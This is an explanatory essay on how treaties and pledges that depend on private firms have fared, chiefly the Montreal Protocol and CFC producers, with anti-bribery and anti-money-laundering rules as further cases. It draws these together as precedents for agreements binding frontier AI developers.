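# Agreements implemented through private industry as precedents for accords binding AI companies

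## How an agreement comes to depend on private firms

Governments negotiate most international agreements and bear the duties in them, but much of what governments want to limit happens inside companies. Chemical manufacturers made the gases that thinned the ozone layer, banks decide how much capital to hold against losses, and private laboratories train the most capable AI models. An agreement on any of these works only if the companies change what they make, sell or report. An *implementing firm* is a company whose conduct determines whether an agreement holds, regardless of who signed it.

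An *accord* is any agreement meant to bind firms, whether a treaty, a set of standards or a voluntary pledge. States that join a treaty are its *parties*, and companies that sign a pledge or code are *signatory companies*. Like most international texts on AI, UNESCO's recommendation has no signatory companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out that the recommendation addresses governments, as most international law does, and offers technology companies only ethical guidance.

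### The chain from text to conduct

International agreements usually reach private firms through national law. Negotiators agree the text, each government turns it into rules for the firms on its territory, and people inside those firms follow the rules or ignore them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out this chain explicitly. Article VII, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *National Implementation Measures*, obliges each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" under its jurisdiction from doing anything the treaty forbids to the state itself, and to enact criminal law to that end. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, explains that national law matters so much because those inspections cover private chemical enterprises as well as government sites.

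An agreement can fail to bind private firms when a state doesn't pass the laws needed to implement it. The OPCW (2025) counted 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, of which 166 had reported implementing legislation. Only 130 had laws covering all the basic measures, and 27 had passed no law or had not sent in the information. A chemical company in one of those 27 states may have no duty under domestic law, even though its government is a party to the treaty.

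Rich countries with working courts have gaps too. In December 2009 Thai forces seized a cargo plane in Bangkok that was carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran, in violation of a United Nations embargo. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, traces the hire of the plane to a company whose sole director was a short-order cook in Auckland. GT Group had recruited her and paid her fifteen dollars for each document she signed. GT Group's part was legal, because New Zealand law required companies to name one director and let the real owners stay anonymous.

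A government can also pass the right law and leave it unused. The Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997, drawn up by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, commits its 46 members to punish their own companies for bribing officials abroad. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, describe a two-tiered problem in which first the state and then the firm may fail to comply. A government that prosecutes puts its own exporters at a disadvantage, so it has a reason to pass the law without seriously enforcing it. Firms can likewise adopt an anti-corruption plan that nobody in the company takes seriously but that reduces the penalty if prosecutors catch them. However, the United States prosecutes companies headquartered elsewhere, so a firm may comply for fear of American courts even while its own government does nothing.

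The behaviour of firms is the hardest part of the chain to observe, and an experiment on shell companies is one of the few studies to observe it directly. It tested compliance with rules from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. The FATF began blacklisting uncooperative countries in 2000, and by 2007 none remained on the list for failing to commit to its standards. Findley and colleagues then posed as customers seeking anonymous companies and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms that sell incorporation services, in 181 countries. Half of the replies failed to ask for certified photo identification, and half of those asked for no photo identification at all. Firms in tax havens obeyed the rules more often than firms in wealthy countries, and BYU News' *No ID needed to form a shell company, study finds* identifies compliance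 as especially weak in the United States, which had pressed the standards on others. The researchers never completed a purchase, so some of these firms might have asked for identification later. Even allowing generously for that, the blacklist did not measure how firms behaved.

Under the treaties on ozone, tobacco and chemical weapons, states make promises and then pass laws that apply to firms. Regulators and other officials can also agree a common standard without a treaty, which each then applies at home. Examples are the FATF's rules, the Basel standards on bank capital and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments. Alternatively, firms can make a pledge themselves and carry it out through company policy instead of national law. A pledge is quick to make, but often nobody is responsible for checking it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments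 to the White House?* (2025) notes that the AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House had no monitoring mechanism.

### Adherence, compliance and effect

Because each link can fail separately, there are at least three ways to judge whether an agreement worked. *Formal adherence* means joining the agreement and writing its rules into law or company policy. *Firm compliance* means that firms do what the rules require. *Effect* is the change the agreement caused in the underlying problem, and estimating it requires a judgment about what would have happened without the agreement.

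The Anti-Bribery Convention shows how far firms' conduct can differ from their governments' formal adherence. Most members joined soon after 1997 and passed the necessary laws fairly quickly, so formal adherence was high within a few years. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam with a technique that protects the respondent. Managers see a list of activities and report only how many apply to their firm. A randomly chosen group gets the same list with bribery added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of firms that bribe.

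Before the convention's enforcement stage began in 2010, companies from member countries operating in Vietnam were slightly more likely to bribe than companies from non-member countries, which were mostly Taiwanese and Singaporean. Members then began sending review teams to check whether each government was enforcing its law. Bribery during business registration fell by nearly twenty percentage points among members' firms, but the fall came from the small set of firms whose home governments actively prosecuted. The data on bribes in public procurement were inconclusive. Over the same years, bribery by firms from non-member countries rose enough to offset the improvement, according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?* Adherence therefore came early, but compliance came about a decade later and only in part, and the net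 effect on bribery in Vietnam may have been close to zero.

### What tilts a firm towards compliance

*Concentration* is how few firms account for most of the controlled activity. Crippa and colleagues cite an estimate that 100 fossil fuel producers account for 52 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions since the mid-1700s. The trade in shell companies, by contrast, has thousands of small sellers. Inspectors can watch a few firms more easily than thousands, but a few firms can also organise a lobby more easily, and it is not obvious in advance which matters more.

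A *substitute* is a product or practice that lets a firm keep earning while obeying an agreement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists alternative technologies among the conditions that allowed the ozone treaty to succeed. Under anti-bribery rules, the substitute for a bribe is a better bid, which some firms cannot offer. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*, found that more productive firms bribe less. Firms with little chance of winning contracts fairly have the most to lose from these rules.

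A *backstop* is a penalty, law or loss of market access that follows if firms do not comply. There is fairly good evidence that backstops matter. By Crippa and colleagues' count, members of the Anti-Bribery Convention enforced 259 cases in 2005–2009 and 641 in 2010–2014, the period in which their firms changed. The shell-company emails partly support this. Telling firms about the international rules had no significant effect, whereas naming the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service, reduced violations. But mentioning legal penalties did not help, and in some analyses it lowered compliance. Firms seem to respond to an agency they expect to act, and rather little to the mere existence of a penalty.

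### Outside producers and leakage

Even perfect compliance can leave the problem where it was if somebody else takes over the business. An *outside producer* is a firm that supplies the controlled thing and is not bound, because its state or the firm itself has not joined. *Leakage* is extra activity among those not bound, or hidden from control, that offsets the cuts made by those who comply. The standard measure comes from climate policy, where the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines it for carbon emissions. In general form:

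leakage rate = rise in activity among those not bound ÷ cut in activity among those bound

Suppose the firms under an accord cut their output of a chemical from 100 tonnes to 60, and outside producers raise theirs from 20 to 30 in response. The leakage rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25 per cent, and total output falls by 30 tonnes instead of 40. If the outside producers had raised their output to 70 tonnes, the rate would be 50 ÷ 40, or 125 per cent, and total output would rise by 10 tonnes. Any rate above 100 per cent means the accord has increased total output.

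The IPCC describes two main channels of carbon leakage. Production moves to places with looser rules, and lower demand in the regulated countries pushes down the world price of fuel, so other countries burn more. Measured leakage rates tend to be modest. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, covers 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020 and puts the median rate at about 3 per cent and the average at 14 per cent. The average is much higher because some combinations of sector and country have high leakage rates, including some in basic metals and some in small open economies.

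Leakage can be much greater with bribery. When a company from a member country stops bribing, what a corrupt official can offer is worth as much as before, and a company from a non-member country has a better chance of winning it, so the expected return on its bribe rises. Researchers disagree about method in judging whether this happened in Vietnam. Jensen and Malesky used non-members' firms to estimate what members' firms would have done without the convention, and corruption among foreign investors did seem to be growing anyway after Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. On that assumption, the rise in bribery among non-members' firms makes the convention look more effective. If the convention itself caused the rise, as Chapman and colleagues argue, the same numbers make it look nearly useless.

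Crippa and colleagues distinguished compliance from leakage by comparing markets with different levels of competition between members' firms and outsiders. Leakage should appear only where the two compete for the same business, so any change where they rarely compete must be compliance. They found evidence of both in records of cross-border bribery cases from 2000 to 2019, excluding cases that the briber's own country had been first to pursue. Where competition was low, bribery by members' firms fell by an amount about equal to its earlier average. At the very highest levels of competition, though not on average, outsiders added nearly twice as many cases as members' firms removed, a leakage rate of nearly 200 per cent. The records include only discovered bribes. Leakage can also occur when bound firms use intermediaries. Chapman and colleagues found that companies from enforcing countries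 operating in Vietnam were more likely to hide bribes by subcontracting to local businesses.

### Older regimes as a reference class for AI

A *reference class* is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new one. For example, someone can estimate how late a new bridge will be from how late the last thirty bridges were, before looking at the plans. *Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have made too few accords with each other to form a reference class, so writers on AI governance have drawn on cases from other industries.

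Proposals for governing AI draw on precedents from several industries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding rules with inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), and compares money launderers who split transactions to stay under a reporting threshold with developers who might split a training run across several cloud providers. It notes that the comparison fails for a company that owns its computers, because financial rules work through banks and such a company needs no intermediary. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to which American nuclear operators belong, as an unusually effective case of self-regulation. *Global Governance* (2024), from Microsoft, a company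 that the rules would bind, includes a case study of the Basel and FATF bodies and makes industry standards the first of three layers of AI governance, below domestic regulation and international institutions.

Most of this literature is about states. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examine five security agreements and give an instance of non-compliance for each, all by governments: Iran, Syria, the Soviet Union and, twice, Russia. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement for clues about how a limit on AI training, signed by the NATO countries and China, might end. Companies appear as interested parties that would try to meet the conditions for lifting the limit, whatever the purpose of those conditions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance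 Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and mentions private industry's dominance in AI mainly as a reason the lessons may not carry over. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, is more relevant to firms. It examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that dealings between public and private bodies are unavoidable for the most consequential technologies.

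If the dominance of private industry sets AI apart from nuclear weapons, the better precedents are regimes in which private industry was already dominant, or at least indispensable. The regimes for ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear exports, tobacco, bank capital and chemical weapons all qualify. So do two codes with no treaty behind them, that of the nuclear operators' institute and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety programme. These cases also differ in useful ways. Some makers of ozone-depleting chemicals had a replacement to sell, while the tobacco convention targets the product that cigarette companies depend on.

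The set of precedents has to include disappointments, because looking only at successes would not reveal which of their common features mattered. The failures might share all of them. Two examples are the Basel standards, which covered banks in most large economies when the 2008 financial crisis struck, and Responsible Care, which for years relied heavily on its members to judge their own performance.

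Even carefully selected cases come from a biased record. Findley and colleagues warn that states may sign the agreements they find easiest to keep, in which case high compliance reflects which promises they chose more than the rule's effect. Companies can choose their pledges in the same way. Seven cases from different decades are also too few to give a probability, but they can support a judgement about which conditions accompanied compliance, and how regularly.

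## CFC producers and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases made of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, so by the 1970s manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and baths for cleaning circuit boards. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Later revisions banned them. Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018), several of whom had helped to run the treaty, report in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* that the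 parties had phased out 99 per cent of the controlled substances by 2017.

The companies that made CFCs fought controls for about a decade and then supported them. Few other companies that had to implement an agreement have changed sides so completely, and the reasons are still disputed.

### A concentrated industry with poor margins

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts DuPont's share of CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s at over half in the United States and nearly a quarter worldwide. DuPont, Allied Chemical in the United States, Hoechst in Germany, ICI in Britain and Atochem in France together dominated world output, according to *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018). Membership of the producers' joint programmes to test substitutes gives a fair idea of how few firms had to change. Thirteen companies took part when the programmes were set up in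 1987 and 1988, and membership had grown to 17 by the mid-1990s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

CFCs were also a small part of these firms' sales, bringing in 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's. A company can give up a product of that size without putting itself at risk, although the managers of the division that makes it may object.

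CFC producers had already faced one round of controls. In 1975 SC Johnson, a large maker of household sprays, announced it would stop using CFCs, and other consumer brands followed. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC sales at risk. The United States banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Most European governments did not, so ICI and Atochem went on selling to spray makers while American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. Lost demand left American plants with too much capacity. Prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts.

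DuPont resisted throughout this period. It helped pay for academic research on the ozone theory, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a significant threat to health or the environment. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 1980 to control other uses of CFCs, DuPont helped found a lobby of producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The threat of regulation faded under the Reagan administration. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, by Falkner's account, but it now stopped the work because customers would not pay more for a replacement while they could still buy CFCs.

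### DuPont's reversal

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every spring. The "ozone hole" surprised scientists because theory had predicted a slow decline over decades. They did not yet agree on its cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

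In September 1986, shortly after a similar statement from the Alliance, DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs, by which it meant something close to a freeze. The EPA and environmental groups wanted a phase-out within ten years, whereas DuPont preferred 20 to 30. Edward Parson, a historian of the ozone negotiations, wrote in a reply published by Grist (2011) that US producers protested when the United States pushed for deep cuts. They said they had never agreed to a 50 per cent reduction, and felt that they were "being punished for their good deed". DuPont still accepted the finished treaty. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it preferred a diluted international rule to a faster domestic one, and its support depended on assurances from US officials that European producers would gain no advantage.

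DuPont's position changed again within three weeks. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that scientific evidence did not point to the need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". A Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, reproduces the letter. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended ending production, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would leave the CFC business.

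### What a worldwide cap was worth

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that by 1986 DuPont had commercial reasons to want international controls. It earned little on CFCs. European rivals had profited from a ban that applied only to Americans, and DuPont faced the prospect of another. The substitutes required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep out smaller competitors. DuPont expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA convened in 1987 gave a lower estimate, putting the cost of producing them at three to five times the cost of CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. Buyers could afford either figure in many uses, because the refrigerant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, but they would not pay it voluntarily.

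An example shows why it mattered how widely the rule applied. Suppose a leading producer sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at $1.50 a kilogram and makes them for $1.40. Its substitute sells for $7.50 and costs $6.50 to make, including the new plant. The starting price and the ratio between the two products' prices come from the estimates above, but the quantities, costs and later prices are invented.

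| Rule | CFC sales | CFC price per kg | Profit on CFCs | Profit on substitute | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100,000 tonnes | $1.50 | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| Home country alone halves output | 50,000 tonnes | $1.50 | $5 million | none | $5 million |
| All countries halve output | 50,000 tonnes | $2.00 | $30 million | $20 million on 20,000 tonnes | $50 million |
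| All countries ban CFCs | none | n/a | none | $40 million on 40,000 tonnes | $40 million |

If only the home country restricts CFCs and imports stay legal, foreign CFCs hold the price at $1.50, nobody buys the substitute, and the producer loses half its profit. Under a worldwide cap, buyers compete for a limited supply, so the margin on each kilogram of CFC rises from 10 cents to 60 cents, and some customers move to the substitute. The producer then earns several times what it did before, even though the example assumes that it never regains most of the lost tonnage because buyers recycle or switch to something other than the substitute.

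The price rise in the example is probably too small. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) cites a 1983 estimate that holding CFC output at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. On the other hand, the table leaves out the cost of research. DuPont spent over $30 million on finding substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, about as much as the whole gain in the example. A cap would therefore have been profitable only after some years, and only for a company that could fund the research until then. Governments can also take back some of the gain, as the United States Congress did by taxing CFCs to capture part of the windfall from restricted supply. A tax of 50 cents a kilogram would remove $25 million of the $50 million in the third row.

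### Patents and the hidden breakthrough

According to a popular version of the profit argument, DuPont turned against CFCs because its patents were running out. Toth wrote on the website Daily Torch that the patent on Freon, DuPont's brand name for CFCs, expired in 1979, just after the American ban began. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, also said in 1990 that patents no longer protected CFCs and that the treaty let companies market "new, more profitable compounds".

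The dates do not support patent expiry as an explanation for DuPont's decision. General Motors, DuPont's partner in developing Freon, published its findings in 1930 and received a US patent in 1935, according to Salem Press. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant, so this one would have expired in 1952. *The Organic Fluorochemicals Industry*, an industry survey from around 1960, lists General Chemical, Pennsalt and Union Carbide as American producers alongside DuPont. By 1986 DuPont had faced competition in CFCs for decades. DuPont officials also told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had no influence on the decision, though their denial alone would be weak evidence.

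Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, which later became the leading CFC replacement in refrigeration. He also counts more than 20 applications for patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. These patents make it easy to claim that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and used the treaty to profit from it. Parson traces that claim to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British rival. His description matches an article by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner. The later paper by Maxwell and Briscoe is more careful and reports the breakthrough only as something European producers feared.

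Dugoua counted patents and scientific articles that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes, and compared the counts with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Hardly any patents on the substitutes appeared before 1987. Afterwards patenting rose by about 400 per cent, or by about 135 per cent under a different statistical method. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would likely have patented them in a burst once the treaty made them valuable. Instead, patenting climbed gradually, with a clear effect from 1989.

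These findings can be reconciled with Pielke's. Chemists had known the candidate molecules since the 1930s, but they lacked affordable ways to make them in bulk, results on toxicity, and compressors and lubricants that worked with them. In 1986 DuPont had a head start on some of this work and good reason to think it would do well in a competition to develop substitutes, but it had no product ready to sell.

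### Science, the public, the law and profit

DuPont probably reversed its position because regulation had become more likely by 1986, since profit alone does not explain the timing. Margins on CFCs had been poor since the late 1970s and DuPont patented its HFC process in 1980, yet it closed its research programme soon afterwards and spent the next few years defending CFCs.

Public opinion contributed less than people often assume, at least directly. Pielke cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. Consumers had mattered much more in 1975, when their rejection of CFC sprays helped start the events that led American producers to want equal rules for everyone.

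The case that science drove DuPont's decisions is strongest for March 1988, when the company abandoned a position its chairman had put in writing earlier that month. A DuPont executive later told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. However, managers understood that the scientific panel's findings would bring deadlines forward. Falkner observes that the panel's report prescribed no policy, and that most industries using CFCs still defended the existing 50 per cent cut after reading it. The scientific case was even weaker in 1986, when DuPont first shifted its position.

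The European producers ICI and Atochem had access to the same science as the American firms and stood to gain from the same substitutes, but their governments had shown little interest in strict controls, and Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. This suggests that the threat of domestic law was the main reason the American firms changed position, although it is only one comparison and the Europeans also had a spray-can market left to lose. In *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), Grundmann objects to any account that relies only on a chemical company's pursuit of profit or only on agreement among scientists. The evidence best supports the view that the prospect of American law, which the science had made credible, explains when DuPont changed position. Profit explains why it asked for an international rule once it expected to be regulated anyway.

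### How substitutes set the pace of revision

The 1987 treaty was modest, and most of the reduction in CFCs came from later amendments. Falkner mainly argues that companies' choices about technology largely determined how fast governments felt able to act. No government seriously considered running its own research programme, so negotiators depended on firms to tell them what was feasible. The UN Environment Programme invited industry experts onto its technology panel, which judged in 1989 that countries could cut CFCs by over 95 per cent by 2000. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production by that year. In 1991 the panel thought that nearly all consumption could end between 1995 and 1997, and in Copenhagen in 1992 the parties moved the production deadline for developed countries to 1996.

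Individual companies could shift a government's position. Hoechst said in April 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995, and Germany then pressed the rest of the European Community for a faster timetable. At the London meeting, the Community asked for a 1997 deadline. DuPont doubted that this was possible, and the United States and Japan insisted on 2000. The meeting adopted the later date.

Competition kept the development of CFC substitutes moving. The producers shared toxicity tests, which saved each of them time and money, but competed to commercialise the results. In 1988 observers did not expect HFC-134a to be produced on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI. Customers also helped. Andersen and colleagues recount how car makers jointly promised to adopt HFC-134a before regulators had approved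 it, which gave chemical companies the confidence to build plants.

Some customers replaced CFCs without the producers' help. Electronics companies had insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without CFC-113, and the producers agreed that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. AT&T and others then found that they could use water-based or plant-derived cleaners, or redesign the process to avoid cleaning altogether. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. Refrigeration companies, which had close ties to the CFC producers, waited for them to supply a replacement, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Both industries faced the same treaty, but their results differed because of whether firms had, or were willing to look for, their own substitutes.

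### Defending the replacements

The chemical industry first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), in which hydrogen takes the place of some of the chlorine. HCFCs still damage ozone, but less than CFCs do. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. The 1987 treaty controlled neither group, and companies invested heavily in both.

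Once the producers had invested in substitutes, they lobbied to protect them much as they had once protected CFCs. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. It told Congress that other technologies could not yet cover every use, and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment in substitutes. This argument suited DuPont, but it had some force, because a company that expects a ban in ten years may not build the plant that would let its customers give up CFCs now. Congress still limited HCFCs in 1990. The producers did better internationally, where the London meeting set only a non-binding goal of ending HCFC use by 2040. In 1992 the American delegation, with French support, secured permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030. Three years later the parties set a general deadline of 2020 for developed countries,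 with ten more years for servicing existing equipment.

Producers disagreed among themselves. ICI had moved more decisively to HFCs than DuPont and Atochem, and it told the British government that an early switch was feasible. European governments, apart from France, began to advocate faster action on HCFCs, while the United States, which had led on CFCs, now urged delay.

Alternatives from outside the industry sometimes broke the producers' hold on the market. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, cheap gases that do not harm ozone and have little effect on the climate. By 1996 hydrocarbons had taken 90 per cent of the German household market, and Hoechst had lost sales as a result. American safety rules kept the design out of the United States. In the long run, demand for the chemical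 industry's replacements was smaller than the industry had hoped. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of former uses ended up with fluorinated chemicals; the rest switched to other technologies, needed smaller quantities, or disappeared. In 2016 the parties agreed to reduce HFCs, and *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) reports that HCFC concentrations in the atmosphere have started to fall.

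### Methyl bromide and the American growers

The same treaty also covered methyl bromide, for which the affected firms had no comparably good substitute. Before planting, growers inject the gas into soil to kill worms, fungi and weeds at once. Because it also destroys ozone, the parties added it to the treaty's controls in 1992. They later agreed that developed countries should stop using it by 2005, except for quarantine treatments and "critical uses". A government could claim a critical use if growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and if losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market.

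American strawberry and tomato growers relied heavily on that clause. They argued that other fumigants controlled pests less reliably and cut yields, and California limited how much of one leading alternative they could apply in any one area. They also pointed to competitors in Mexico, which, as a developing country, had until 2015 to stop using methyl bromide. For 2005, when the phase-out was due, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exemptions shrank as growers adapted, and the last ones covered 2016.

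A few bromine companies made most of the world's methyl bromide, so the market was about as concentrated as the market for CFCs. Concentration alone therefore cannot have produced quick compliance. The burden fell on growers, who would earn nothing from selling a replacement, and the treaty gave them a legal way to ask for more time. Because they used it openly, the United States stayed within the rules while the gas remained in use, so the delay weakened the treaty's effect but hardly counted as poor compliance.

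### The Multilateral Fund

Most developing countries had few reasons to join in 1987. Industrialised countries consumed more than 80 per cent of CFCs, while China, India and others were expanding production to supply refrigerators to people who had never owned one. Producers in these countries had no research programmes comparable with DuPont's. In an interview for GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, Adil Najam, a scholar of environmental diplomacy, argues that the established firms saw that their research advantage meant a limit on CFCs would hurt their new rivals more than themselves. Under the treaty as first written, a CFC maker in India would have had a ten-year delay before losing its market to foreign companies.

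The parties created the Multilateral Fund in London in 1990 to change that calculation. Rich countries pay into it, and it covers the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up ozone-depleting chemicals, meaning the extra cost compared with carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory would have spent $1 million on new equipment anyway, and CFC-free equipment costs $1.4 million, the fund can pay the $400,000 difference. Developing countries qualify if they use less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year. A committee split equally between donor and recipient countries approves the projects. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund had been agreed. By 2019 contributions had reached $4 billion.

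Access to technology was harder to settle than money. Developing countries wanted guaranteed licences for the new chemicals, but the London agreement contained only a promise to facilitate transfer, and DuPont and the other patent holders kept control of their processes. The consequences seem to have been milder than feared. C2ES (2016), an American climate policy institute, reviewed how the fund treated patent costs and found that many projects needed only technology that had never been patented or whose patents had expired. It adds that in other cases, the fund may have paid less for licences because it preferred the cheapest option and limited operating costs.

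Besides offering money through the fund, the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frank Biermann, a political scientist whom GESDA interviewed, considers it still unclear whether the money or the trade threat did more. Multinational companies made some of the change in developing countries themselves. Andersen and colleagues report that 80 to 90 per cent of ozone-depleting solvents in Thailand went into exports that multinationals manufactured there, and that these companies pledged to stop using them within a year of stopping at home. Local CFC makers had no such parent company and no new chemical to sell. From 1999 the fund paid producers in China and India to close their CFC plants in stages, which gave them a financial reason to comply, as DuPont had from the new chemicals developed in its own laboratories.

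## CFC production that escaped the ozone treaty

Cutting the supply of CFCs raised their price, which rewarded any producer free to ignore the cut. Article 4 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) addressed this by restricting trade with countries that had not joined. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in January 1993. They also had to list products containing CFCs and stop importing those products from non-parties, and to refuse new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports that would help a non-party make CFCs.

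A country could stay outside the treaty and still trade with its parties if it gave them data showing that it kept to the same limits. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that a committee of ten parties reviewed data from 22 such states and accepted 13.

### Why staying out became a loss

The economist Scott Barrett and the policy researcher Duncan Brack have argued that the trade rules in Article 4 left countries worse off outside the treaty than inside it. Without these rules, a non-party could have sold CFCs to customers in member countries at the new, higher price, and its people would still have benefited from the recovering ozone layer. Under Article 4, a non-party's CFC makers lost those customers, its refrigerator makers lost export markets, and if it had no CFC plants, it lost most of its suppliers.

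A country outside the treaty loses more export sales as more countries join. Suppose a non-party exports 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, spread evenly across world demand. If members account for a fifth of demand, it loses 2,000 tonnes of sales and can probably find other buyers. *HFC Smuggling* (Welch, 2017) puts members' share of world CFC consumption at about 83 per cent when the treaty took effect in 1989. At that level, the exporter loses 8,300 tonnes and has to compete with every other outsider for the remaining buyers. The threat to cut off trade was believable because outsiders depended on members' markets, as AI developers depend on advanced chips, and because members' own producers gained when a cheaper rival lost access.

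Membership became universal in September 2009, when East Timor joined as the 196th party. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) credits the trade rules for this. Victor, more cautiously, wrote only that the threat helps explain why so many countries joined. The Multilateral Fund's payments gave developing countries another reason to join.

Article 4 cannot be used against a company whose government has joined the treaty. As membership spread, producers outside the treaty became rare, and most leakage came from member-state firms that broke the rules or used an exemption.

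### The black market of the 1990s

The European Union stopped most CFC production in 1995, a year before the deadline for developed countries, but developing countries had until 2010. Old refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed refilling, so CFCs sold for much more there. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, cost $2 a kilogram in China and sold for $35 in the EU if the seller could pass it off as recycled, according to *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), a history of the illegal trade by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. In the United States, Welch reports, containers that cost $35 to produce sold for over $500 by the late 1990s.

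The recycled label mattered because trade in recycled CFCs stayed legal. New and recycled gas differ only in their impurities. One Chinese exporter told the Agency's undercover investigators that it lowered the purity of new CFC-12 for clients who needed an import licence. In 1995 the European Commission allowed a British company to import 2,000 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs from Russia, where factories were still making new CFCs and nobody had much reason to recover old ones.

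Much of the Russian gas went on to the United States. Brokers brought it into Britain under a customs scheme for goods due to be re-exported. They declared a destination in Latin America or the Caribbean, where CFCs were still legal, and then diverted it to American buyers. A Florida shipping company imported more than 3,000 tonnes using papers that falsely stated the cargo had left the country. US authorities estimated that between 7,500 and 15,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-12 entered in 1994–95. The smugglers and brokers gained most, and they could undercut legal sellers because they also avoided a federal tax on CFCs.

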